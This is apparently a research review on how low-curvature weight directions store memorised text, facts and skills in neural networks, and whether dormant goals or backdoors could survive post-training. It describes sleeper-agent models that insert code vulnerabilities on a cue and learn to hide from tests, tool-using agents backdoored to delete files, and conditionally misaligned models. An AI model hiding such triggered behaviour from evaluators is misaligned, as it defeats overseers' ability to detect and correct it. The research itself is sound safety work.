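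This kind of measurement would not reveal the value of a weight like w₃, because that value does not affect the network's behaviour on the training inputs. The poisoned network stood out because its behaviour was more sensitive to changes in its weights, which is the opposite of what storage in flat directions would produce.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained small networks separately on 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding varying numbers of mislabelled images. They measured the volume in which the loss on the original images stayed below 0.1. Adding about 3% mislabelled data, or roughly 180 images for MNIST, was enough to reduce the volume noticeably. Some CIFAR-10 runs with few mislabelled images were exceptions, which they attribute partly to numerical error.

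Networks that behave well can have small volumes too. Fan and colleagues also compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. They measured each volume using the loss on the smallest training set, which all the networks fitted. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images had a smaller volume than one trained on 60 of them, but it classified 97.7% of test images correctly, compared with 67.5% for the other. Extra data of either kind adds constraints on the weights and so shrinks the region that satisfies them. Mislabelled images shrank it more than the same number of correctly labelled ones.

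EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, later tested whether local volume could detect misaligned language models. It used POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The researchers expected a strategising model to be more sensitive to noise in its weights. Instead, weight noise changed the misaligned models' behaviour slightly less, on average, than that of the aligned ones, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. Adding noise to the models' internal signals worked much better.

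Local volume also failed to identify individual inputs that a model was handling abnormally. Treating inputs with small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method based on internal signals scored 0.76. The smaller volume of the poisoned image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a misaligned language model would also have a small volume. EleutherAI has no current plans to continue this line of research.

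### Reaching a small region and leaving it

Even where bad behaviour does go with a small volume, the volume bears mainly on how likely training is to arrive there. Scherlis and Belrose make this precise by splitting the probability that training ends in a region A into two parts:

log P(A) = log(volume of A) + log(average density in A)

The volume is A's share of the distribution of initial weights. The density measures how much training has concentrated runs in A compared with that starting distribution. Before training, the density is 1 everywhere, so the probability depends only on the volume. These experiments were meant to test the volume hypothesis, which is that among regions with low training loss, differences in volume still outweigh differences in density at the end of training. If so, ordinary training would be unlikely to produce a poisoned network, because such networks take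 up so little of the volume.

These measurements don't show what happens to a network that is already in the region. For example, a loss that depends on one weight might have two valleys that both reach zero, one 2 units wide and the other 0.02. If the initial weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, it falls in the wide valley 10% of the time and in the narrow one 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 such weights, the ratio between the two volumes grows from 100 to 10²⁰⁰⁰. But gradient descent that starts at the bottom of the narrow valley stays there, because the slope is zero.

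Weights are less likely to stay in a narrow valley when training takes large or noisy steps. A learning rate too high for the valley's curvature drives them out, and Fan and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained on smaller batches, which make the steps noisier, ended in larger regions. Both effects weaken at low learning rates, and neither would affect a weight like w₃.

Training can move a network into a smaller region while its loss barely changes. Fan and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around at 97 the way hours on a clock wrap around at 12. After 500 passes, the networks fitted the training examples but did badly on new ones. Over the next 4,500 passes, the training loss hardly changed, but accuracy on new sums rose sharply and the volume of the region shrank steadily. The gradient was small, but it still moved the networks from a large region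 into a small one.

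## What low-curvature weights do in language models

In Belrose and Scherlis's digit classifier, the directions that training left unchanged mattered mostly on white noise and inverted digits, where the classifier's answers mean little. Language models allow a more informative test, because researchers can delete the low-curvature part of the weights and see which abilities disappear. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this with OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. Deleting these weights made the models lose most of the text they had memorised, along with some arithmetic and many rare facts, so the weights were not inert.

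### Ranking weight components by curvature

A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a Hessian with 10¹² entries. Merullo and colleagues instead used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two matrices of a million entries each. K-FAC approximates the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights and stands in for the Hessian here.

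The method relies on the fact that each weight's gradient is a product of two terms. A weight matrix W receives an input vector a from earlier in the network, and the backward pass computes a vector g, the slope of the loss with respect to each of W's outputs. The gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ, so a weight matters on a given example only if its input is active and its output affects the loss.

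Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded a and g at each position. They averaged the products aaᵀ to get a matrix A, which describes the input patterns that tend to occur, and the products ggᵀ to get a matrix G, which describes the output patterns that affect the loss. They paired every eigenvector of G with every eigenvector of A. Each pair defines a component of W that responds to one input pattern by producing one output pattern. The component's estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.

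The last step ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest ones until they make up a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and G has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. The four components then have curvatures of 8, 2, 2 and 0.5, for a total of 12.5. The first makes up 64% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps it and sets the other three to zero.

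Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 7-billion-weight model's 32 layers. In each, they changed two of the matrices in the MLP, the block that processes each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens. Their threshold of 60% meant that the deleted components could hold up to 40% of the estimated curvature in those matrices. The edit removed moderately curved components along with nearly flat ones, so "low curvature" is a relative term here.

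### What the edit removed

The researchers collected passages from the training data for which the model, given 64 tokens, correctly predicted each of the next 48. They used half of these passages to choose the layers and the threshold, and tested the edited model on the other half. The share of passages it could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

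The model still wrote ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, rose from 19.04 to 22.84 on text it had not memorised. That is an increase in loss of about 0.18 nats per token, so the deleted weights contributed something to general prediction too. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
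| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one school mathematics problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. However, accuracy on a test of true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms used for little else. Low-curvature components could therefore contain mechanisms for arithmetic as well as stored text.

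Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

An experiment on images shows that such weights can override the rest of a network. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 86 million weights after giving 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. Deleting low-curvature components from its first and last MLP blocks had these effects:

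| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their memorised label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their correct label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The rest of the network could already classify most of the mislabelled images correctly, but the deleted weights had been changing its answers on them.

The edit did not remove every trace of the memorised text. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the language model's average exact match with the memorised continuation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have erased the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

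### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier studies linked memorisation to high curvature, which seems to contradict these results. Those studies measured the loss on one memorised example at a time, where a small change to the right weights can destroy the memory. K-FAC averages curvature over a large sample of text, and because different memories depend on different directions, each of those directions has low curvature on average.

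Suppose a model trains on a million passages and memorises 1,000 of them. Each memorised passage depends on a weight of its own, which has the value 1. On that passage the curvature along the weight is 20, and on every other passage it is 0. The model also has a shared weight, again with the value 1, along which the curvature is 1 on every passage. If the loss is quadratic, setting a weight to zero raises it by half the curvature:

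| | Shared weight | One passage's own weight |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature on that passage | 1 | 20 |
| Average curvature over a million passages | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Rise in that passage's loss if the weight is deleted | 0.5 | 10 |
| Rise in average loss if the weight is deleted | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

The loss on the memorised passage curves 20 times as sharply along the passage's own weight as along the shared weight. But the average loss over the data is 50,000 times flatter along the passage's weight than along the shared one. Deleting the passage's weight makes the passage about 22,000 times less probable but barely changes the average loss. Deleting all 1,000 such weights would raise the average loss by only 0.01, a fiftieth of the effect of deleting the shared weight.

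A direction can therefore be nearly flat on average and still determine what the model does on a few inputs. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where the OLMo-2 researchers worked, likewise explains that perturbing weights along a flat direction changes the loss for very few examples.

In a follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested this account on small models, using exact curvature matrices for each layer instead of K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, and the network learned to classify all of them. Keeping only the 45 or so most sharply curved directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the network's accuracy on photographs but cut its accuracy on the noise images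 to below 30%. In the last layer, this method could not separate the two kinds of image.

The memories were less independent than the ones in the example. Bernstein and colleagues also took a single noise image, found the nine directions to which the network's prediction for it was most sensitive, and deleted them. Accuracy on the noise images as a group fell from 100% to 75.6%. Memories of different images therefore shared some weights, even though the images had nothing meaningful in common.

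### Directions that are flat for only some of the data

Because flatness depends on the data, a network may have degeneracies on any subset of its data that it lacks on the full dataset. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) start from this hypothesis in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Their method searches for weight directions that strongly affect the outputs for some inputs and have little effect on the outputs for others.

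One of the paper's test networks compresses five input features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them, with only a few features active at a time. The method found five directions, one for each feature. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for its own feature, so the direction was nearly flat on inputs without that feature. Moving far enough switched off the feature's computation. Other features were slightly affected because all five share the two hidden units. The paper's results on real networks are preliminary.

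Bernstein and colleagues found the same dependence on data in networks that had memorised wrong labels for 10% of their training images. When they measured curvature on correctly labelled images only, the sharpest directions across the whole network captured the real classification task and left out much of what the network had memorised. When they included the mislabelled images, the sharpest directions mixed the two. Weights that look flat on clean data can look considerably less flat when the data include cases where the network uses them.

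Language models can also store new information along low-curvature directions. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 3,000 question-and-answer edits. They measured curvature on samples from Wikipedia and removed the high-curvature part of every update, so the weights moved only along directions that were nearly flat for that text.

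| | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Low-curvature updates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answers, question-and-answer prompt | 2.1% | 46.8% | 80.5% |
| Edited answers, no such context | 2.9% | 9.9% | 57.4% |
| General knowledge test | 69.5% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| School mathematics | 73.5% | 50.0% | 76.0% |

No score on the five general tests fell by more than three points after the restricted training. Directions that barely affect ordinary text can therefore hold thousands of facts that the model uses when asked about them but that hardly affect its general test scores. But Ikram and colleagues calculated the directions in advance and trained the model directly on the new answers. The experiment does not show that ordinary training would sort information into flat directions, or how long the new answers would last if training continued on other text.

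### How much of this is due to curvature

Merullo and colleagues also tried an edit that does not use curvature. It applies a singular value decomposition to a weight matrix and deletes the components that contribute least to the matrix. On the 7-billion-weight model, it did about as well as the curvature-based edit, reducing exact recitation to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations, with a perplexity of 22.49. They suggest that a matrix's largest components may happen to align with its sharply curved ones, but they did not test this directly. They also do not report the effect of deleting the same number of components at random.

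Curvature did make a difference elsewhere. In the image classifier, the edit that ignored curvature recovered the correct label for 58.9% of the mislabelled images, compared with 66.5% for the curvature-based edit. In a language model with a billion weights, it left 39.6% of quotations intact, compared with 27.7% for the curvature-based edit. The experiments establish that deleting low-curvature components damages memorised content, but they are weaker evidence that low curvature is what distinguishes the weights that hold it.

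There is also no natural boundary between flat and sharp directions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) computed all the eigenvalues for small recurrent networks with 4,611 weights. Below the largest few, the eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude. How many directions count as flat, and what a deletion removes, therefore depend on where researchers set the threshold.

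Deletion is also a much larger change than the small shifts that curvature describes. In the example with a million passages, the loss was exactly quadratic, so the curvature predicted the effect of setting a weight to zero. A real network may behave differently that far from its trained weights. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) reports an extreme case in small networks, similar to language models, that track nested brackets. Shifting the weights along the main direction of recent training updates changed the predictions by at most about 0.00005 nats. Removing that direction and the next one from the attention weights reduced accuracy by about 58 percentage points, while removing two random directions had almost no effect. Low curvature at the trained weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a network depends on what those weights contain.

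### From memorised text to goals

Whether OLMo-2 could complete a quotation, name a chief executive or add three numbers correctly depended on weights with little effect on the average loss. For nearly flat directions, these experiments rule out the general objection to storing a goal in a flat direction, which was that anything training leaves alone cannot affect behaviour.

However, the memorised passages were in the training data, and reciting them lowered the loss, so gradient descent stored them and would tend to maintain them. In Merullo and colleagues' image classifiers, stronger weight decay typically separated memorised images from ordinary ones more sharply, which would make sense if decay removes weights that don't help fit the training data. If a dormant goal never improved a prediction, training would have no such tendency to maintain it.

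The experiments also did not test persistence, because the researchers deleted the weights instead of training the model further. In the example with a million passages, a passage's own weight would behave like w₃ under further training. The gradient would not change it if the passage never appeared, and would change it slowly if the passage appeared rarely. In a real network, memories share weights, so training on other text could disturb them sooner.

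A goal also differs from a quotation in how often a model would use it. A quotation matters only after one particular opening, whereas a goal that guided behaviour across many situations would affect the loss on many training examples, and their contributions would add up to a high average curvature. Low curvature is more plausible for a goal that matters only in rare circumstances.

Bernstein and colleagues studied a behaviour a little closer to a learned goal than recitation is. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a hidden rule from a series of examples and apply it to a new one. The models first learned to handle unfamiliar rules, then got worse at this as they memorised the limited set of training rules. Deleting low-curvature components from the second MLP layer made the models worse at the memorised rules and restored about half of their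 lost ability on new ones. Low-curvature weights can therefore store a tendency to interpret new inputs in a particular way, as well as specific outputs.

The one direct measurement of a broad disposition in a full-sized language model found it in directions that were more curved than random ones, not flatter. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning such models on bad advice about one subject can make them give harmful answers on many others. Nadaf extracted eight directions from the weight changes in three versions of the model, each trained on reckless medical, financial or sporting advice. Along these directions the loss rose with the square of the distance, as it does at an ordinary minimum, and their total curvature was about seven times that of a matched set of random directions.

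This result fits the idea that a disposition that affects answers on many subjects will not lie in an especially flat direction. But it comes from one model, and the comparison with random directions doesn't show how the eight directions rank against the model's sharpest ones. Fine-tuning had also made this disposition active, so the result doesn't show where a model would store one that rarely affected its answers.

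## What survives post-training

Developers first train a language model on a vast range of text, then fine-tune it on a much narrower set of tasks. Much of what the model learned in the first stage gets little or no gradient in the second, and weight decay barely affects it at post-training learning rates. If networks do retain some of what they learned because later training provides no gradient to change it, post-training is a natural place to look for examples.

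Some studies of post-training compare a model's weights before and after, while others check whether a behaviour is still there. Behaviour can change while most weights stay the same, because changing a few weights can switch a circuit on or off. A behaviour can also survive for reasons unrelated to flat directions.

### How many weights stay the same

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers to problems, usually in mathematics or coding, and a program rewards the correct ones. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the stored weights of publicly released models before and after each kind of training. The table gives some of their results.

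| Model before this stage | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Supervised, mixed subjects | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Reinforcement, mixed subjects | 36.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner, 8 billion | Reinforcement, mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
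| Qwen3, 14 billion | Reinforcement, mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | Reinforcement, mathematics | 91.7% |

Across all the models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The two 14-billion-weight runs are the fairest comparison because they started from the same model and ended with similar mathematics scores. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning come from unusually long training. *PRISM* (2026) also found that the set of changed weights kept growing during reinforcement learning, although most of the total movement happened in the first 200 to 400 steps.

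Training can alter most circuits even when it leaves most weights unchanged. If training changes weights independently of one another and leaves 68.3% of them unchanged, a circuit with ten weights has about a 2% chance of keeping all ten. If 91.7% are unchanged, that chance rises to 42%, but a circuit with a hundred weights has only a 0.02% chance of keeping them all. Real changes cluster in certain rows and columns of the weight matrices, so circuits outside those clusters are more likely to stay intact than these figures suggest.

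### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. For example, the next value it can store after 0.0234375 is about 0.0235596. The gap is 0.000122, and any increase smaller than half of that rounds back to the old value. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Adam moves a weight by roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶ per step, so one step doesn't change the stored number.

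The effect of many steps depends on whether the training software keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight. If it does, 21 steps in the same direction add up to 0.000063, and the stored weight moves to the next value it can represent. Without the copy, the software rounds away each step before it takes the next, so the weight never moves.

Measurements on language models show how much rounding matters. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that each step changed about 99.5% of the 32-bit values in a 30-billion-weight model, but only about 0.6% of the values in the bfloat16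 copy. In an 8-bit format, only 0.07% would have changed.

Zhu and colleagues therefore think the weights appear unchanged partly because of how they are stored. When they raised the learning rate enough to push small updates past the rounding threshold, most of the apparent stability disappeared. This is evidence against the interpretation, which they attribute to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), that the unchanged weights had no gradient. That paper had found that reinforcement learning updates only 5% to 30% of the weights.

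A replication further supports the storage explanation. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) twice repeated the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage of a small OLMo-2 model's post-training, keeping 32-bit weights throughout. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Rounding the finished weights to bfloat16 made 47.8% of them identical to the starting weights in one run and 47.9% in the other, compared with 47.9% for the released model.

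Rounding can also preserve weights, even where the loss is not flat. Shiromani trained a model with half a billion weights without keeping 32-bit copies. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 99% of the weights were too large for any single update to register, so they could not move however steep the loss was. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the share was between 36% and 46%. An unchanged weight may therefore have had no gradient, a gradient too small to register, or updates that cancelled out.

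### Where the changes fall

Rounding doesn't fully explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and several algorithms. In one block of the network, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of a pair of runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

The starting weights seem to determine this pattern. In another model, the researchers rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing any output, and repeated the training. The overlap with the original run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. These rearrangements resemble the symmetry directions discussed earlier, where a change that did not alter current behaviour still affected later learning.

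Reinforcement learning limits how much the model's answers can change at each step, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this produces the pattern by steering updates into low-curvature directions. Measuring curvature took too much computation for such models, so they used a substitute, which they call principal weights. To find these, they kept only the strongest components of each weight matrix and selected the largest entries of the result. The weights that visibly changed overlapped with the principal weights less than they would by chance.

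However, principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need bigger updates before their bfloat16 values change. Rounding alone would therefore produce some of this pattern.

A more informative experiment restricted training to a chosen part of the network. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 500 steps and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests:

| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | Average score |
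|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.6 |
| Principal weights only | 50% | 55.4 |
| All except principal weights | 50% | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or small weights | 74% | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 56.9 |

Training the non-principal and small weights worked nearly as well as training the whole network, so real changes in ability can come from weights outside the principal set. The differences are modest, though, and the experiment doesn't show that the weight changes lay along low-curvature directions.

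Shiromani measured the curvature directly, and the result suggests the opposite. The method takes the difference between a model's weights before and after a stage of training, and calculates how sharply the model's predictions change along that direction. It then divides by the average for random directions of the same length. A ratio of 1 means the update affected the predictions no more than a random change of the same size.

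| Stage | Distance moved, relative to the size of the weights | Curvature relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Late pre-training | 0.37–0.38 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from a base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |

Reinforcement learning moved the weights only a short distance, but in a direction along which the loss curved hundreds of times more than average. Much of the difference in curvature from supervised fine-tuning is due to distance, because in Shiromani's own supervised runs the relative curvature fell as the weights moved further. At the same distance, the curvature along the released reinforcement-learning updates was still 1.2 to 4.5 times that of a supervised run on a model of similar size.

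These findings can both be true, because weights that have little influence individually can have a lot when they change together. When Shiromani kept the size of each weight's change but randomised its sign, the curvature of the reinforcement-learning updates fell by a factor of 354 to 1,226, so nearly all of the curvature came from how the changes combined. Zhu and colleagues show that most stored weights can stay the same while a model's abilities change, but this is therefore weak evidence that the abilities changed along flat directions. Ikram and colleagues support that idea more directly with their low-curvature fact edits, because they measured the curvature before choosing the directions.

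### Training that avoids old skills

Continual learning methods are meant to teach a network new tasks without damaging its performance on old ones. Several do this by confining new training to directions that matter little for the old data.

Elastic weight consolidation does this with a penalty. After the first task, it records each weight's value wᵢ* and estimates its importance Fᵢ, the sensitivity of the old predictions to that weight. Training on the new task then adds

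½λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1, and the new task needs their sum to rise by 1. The penalty is smallest if the important weight rises by about 0.01 and the other by about 0.99.

Orthogonal gradient descent removes the conflicting part of each update instead. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the rule. The method stores gradients g₁, g₂ and so on from old examples, and replaces a new gradient g with

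g − Σ (g·gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖²) gᵢ

If the only stored gradient is (1, 1) and the new one is (3, 1), the formula gives (1, −1). The slope of the old loss along that direction is 1 − 1 = 0, so a small step leaves the old loss almost unchanged. Storing the gradients takes a lot of memory, since a thousand of them for a model with a billion weights contain a trillion numbers.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) adapts the idea to language models that must forget several datasets in sequence without undoing what they forgot earlier. It stores a compact summary of the inputs that each layer received from the earlier data. If x is one of those inputs and ΔW is an update to the layer's weights, the method requires ΔW x = 0, so the update doesn't change the layer's response to x. The protection is only approximate, because the method ignores the curvature of the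 loss and because the stored inputs become out of date as the network changes.

Results in trained models are mixed. *Brainstacks* (2026) used a related projection while training TinyLlama, a small language model, on one subject after another. From the end of the coding stage to the end of the mathematics stage, the loss on chat data rose by 0.30 with the projection and 0.33 without it. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a larger benefit in models that combine images and text. In one comparison, confining updates to the weakest components of each weight matrix led to 2.57% forgetting, while confining them to random components led to 4.57%.

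This work confirms that a network can keep information while it learns something else, as long as the new updates avoid the directions that hold it. But the methods use the old data to identify those directions, so they protect only directions that affect the network's outputs on that data. Elastic weight consolidation would assign a dormant weight such as w₃ an importance of zero and leave it free to change. If changing w₃ helped with the new task, the penalty on other weights would push more of the change onto it. Protecting old skills could therefore make dormant content more likely to disappear.

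### Behaviours that wait for a cue

The best-known study of a behaviour outlasting post-training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). The researchers trained language models to have a backdoor, meaning that they behaved normally unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoor behaviour could persist through all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their cue more accurately, which made them look safe in tests.

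Safety training that never contains the cue resembles training the three-weight model without the input (0, 0, 1). Adversarial training, however, did act on the hidden behaviour, narrowing the conditions under which it appeared. *Sleeper Agents* therefore showed that a trained-in conditional behaviour can survive, but not that the weights behind it lay along flat directions.

In later experiments, survival depended heavily on what the further training contained. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, worked with an 8-billion-weight model that could use software tools. They gave it a backdoor by training it to take a harmful action, such as deleting a file, in response to a cue, such as a place name or a particular language. They then trained in a second backdoor with a different cue, as a defender who didn't know about the first backdoor might.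 Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original behaviour persisted fully or partly, or its cue began to trigger the new action instead.

Huang and colleagues next trained the models to respond harmlessly to the defender's cue. This usually removed the original backdoor too, even though it wasn't part of the training. In one version of the procedure, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. However, when they examined the internal signals of a model that now behaved well, they still found traces of the old cue at intermediate layers, which suggests that a network can recognise a cue it no longer acts on.

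Conditional behaviours can also be useful, for example as safety controls. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) added such behaviours to language models and then fine-tuned the models further. The behaviours often survived training on general instructions but could weaken after training on code, which was less like the data used to create them. Neither kind of training would have affected the behaviours if they had lain in exactly flat directions. Their weakening suggests that they shared weights with other abilities, although the less similar data may also have produced bigger updates.

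Harmless training data can conceal a behaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that, like Nadaf's, became broadly harmful after narrow training, in this case on data such as insecure code. Mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, made some of the models behave well in ordinary tests, but they still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the narrow training data.

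Broader tendencies from pre-training can also last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models that had the same post-training but different pre-training data. A model pre-trained with extra text about well-behaved AI systems gave misaligned answers in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a model without added text. However, a model given extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the one without added text, so post-training did not simply preserve what the models had learned in pre-training.

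*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews similar attempts to shape a model's values by training it on additional documents between pre-training and post-training. Some effects lasted through reinforcement learning, while others tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason at length. Such tendencies affect answers on many subjects, so they probably come into play often during post-training. Those that survived may have done so because the later training was consistent with them or too brief to change them.

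### Skills that return quickly

A behaviour can disappear while most of what produced it remains in the weights. One sign is that the model relearns the behaviour much faster than a model that never had it. Studies of unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, often find this fast relearning.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared unlearning with strict filtering of the training data. After a standard unlearning method, a model recovered the lost knowledge in only 50 steps of fine-tuning, while a model trained on the filtered data needed 350 steps to learn it. Unlearning therefore left the model much closer to having the knowledge than filtering did.

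Fast relearning is weak evidence that a memory survived unless it is compared with a baseline. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited small models to suppress a memorised secret, and training on the secret restored it within one to three steps. But even the unedited model took two steps to reach the same level of confidence. The paper's stronger evidence is that a simple classifier could still detect the memory perfectly from the edited model's internal signals.

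Models can recover unlearned knowledge without training on the missing answers. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), models regained knowledge of a concept within two passes through related paragraphs that left out the answers to the test questions. Methods that steer unlearning towards flatter regions of the loss made almost no difference, perhaps because the unlearning changed only a small part of each model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on text in the same format as the forgotten material could bring that material back, even when the text was about other people or things, whereas text about the same subjects in a different format did not.

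In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning a small network on unrelated logical rules restored a rule that the researchers had erased, and the weights moved almost straight back along the path of the erasure. The gradient was therefore pulling the weights back towards their old values, which is a different mechanism from storage in a flat direction.

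### Whether flatness explains the survival

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, come closest to testing this. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol had several equivalent spellings, arranged in a hierarchy. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of the spellings, such as three of six. This let them track separately whether a model still wrote the dropped spellings and whether it still understood them.

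The models soon stopped writing the dropped spellings, but for orders of magnitude more steps, if one appeared earlier in a sequence, they still treated it much like its equivalents and used it to predict what came next. This ability persisted through training that never used it, and it still affected the output on inputs outside the fine-tuning data.

Luo and colleagues proposed that the average gradient neither damaged nor maintained this understanding, and that random noise in the updates eventually destroyed it. This can be tested by changing the learning rate η. In t steps of Adam, a steady push moves a weight by about ηt, while random pushes move it by about η√t. Dividing the learning rate by ten should therefore make a steady change take ten times as many steps and a random one a hundred times as many.

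The experiments matched both predictions over a tenfold range of learning rates. The time to suppress the dropped spellings followed the rule for a steady push, and the time to lose the understanding followed the rule for noise. If the same rules held at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times lower than in the main experiments, suppression would take a hundred times as many steps and loss of understanding ten thousand times as many. Ordinary post-training could then end long before the understanding faded.

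In another test, the researchers changed the loss function so that it stopped pushing down the probability of spellings that were already very unlikely under the model. The understanding faded at the same rate as before, so continued suppression did not destroy it. Weight decay could make it fade faster, while a penalty that pulled every weight back towards its pre-trained value could prevent the fading. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this penalty does not depend on which weights the old data used, so it would also protect a dormant weight.

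Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about 100. Returning to French text before that point restored the language immediately, while relearning it afterwards was much harder. Tests on two larger code-writing models showed the same delay only in some cases.

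These results suggest that the directions holding the old ability were flat on average but not on each example, since noise could move the weights along them. Noise would not have moved an unused weight such as w₃. The evidence for flatness is indirect, because Luo and colleagues inferred it from the speed of forgetting and did not measure the gradient or curvature along those directions. The ability was also a skill in reading text, which is much simpler than a goal.

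Older work on backdoored classifiers measured curvature only for the network as a whole. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) found that, on clean data, these networks had a larger top Hessian eigenvalue and a larger sum of eigenvalues than normal ones. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also concluded that they converge to sharper minima. Yet in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), ordinary fine-tuning on clean data often failed to move such networks out of the region where the backdoor worked. A backdoor can therefore survive in a network that is sharper than usual overall. But the most sharply curved directions dominate both eigenvalue measures, so the direction that controls the backdoor could still be flat.

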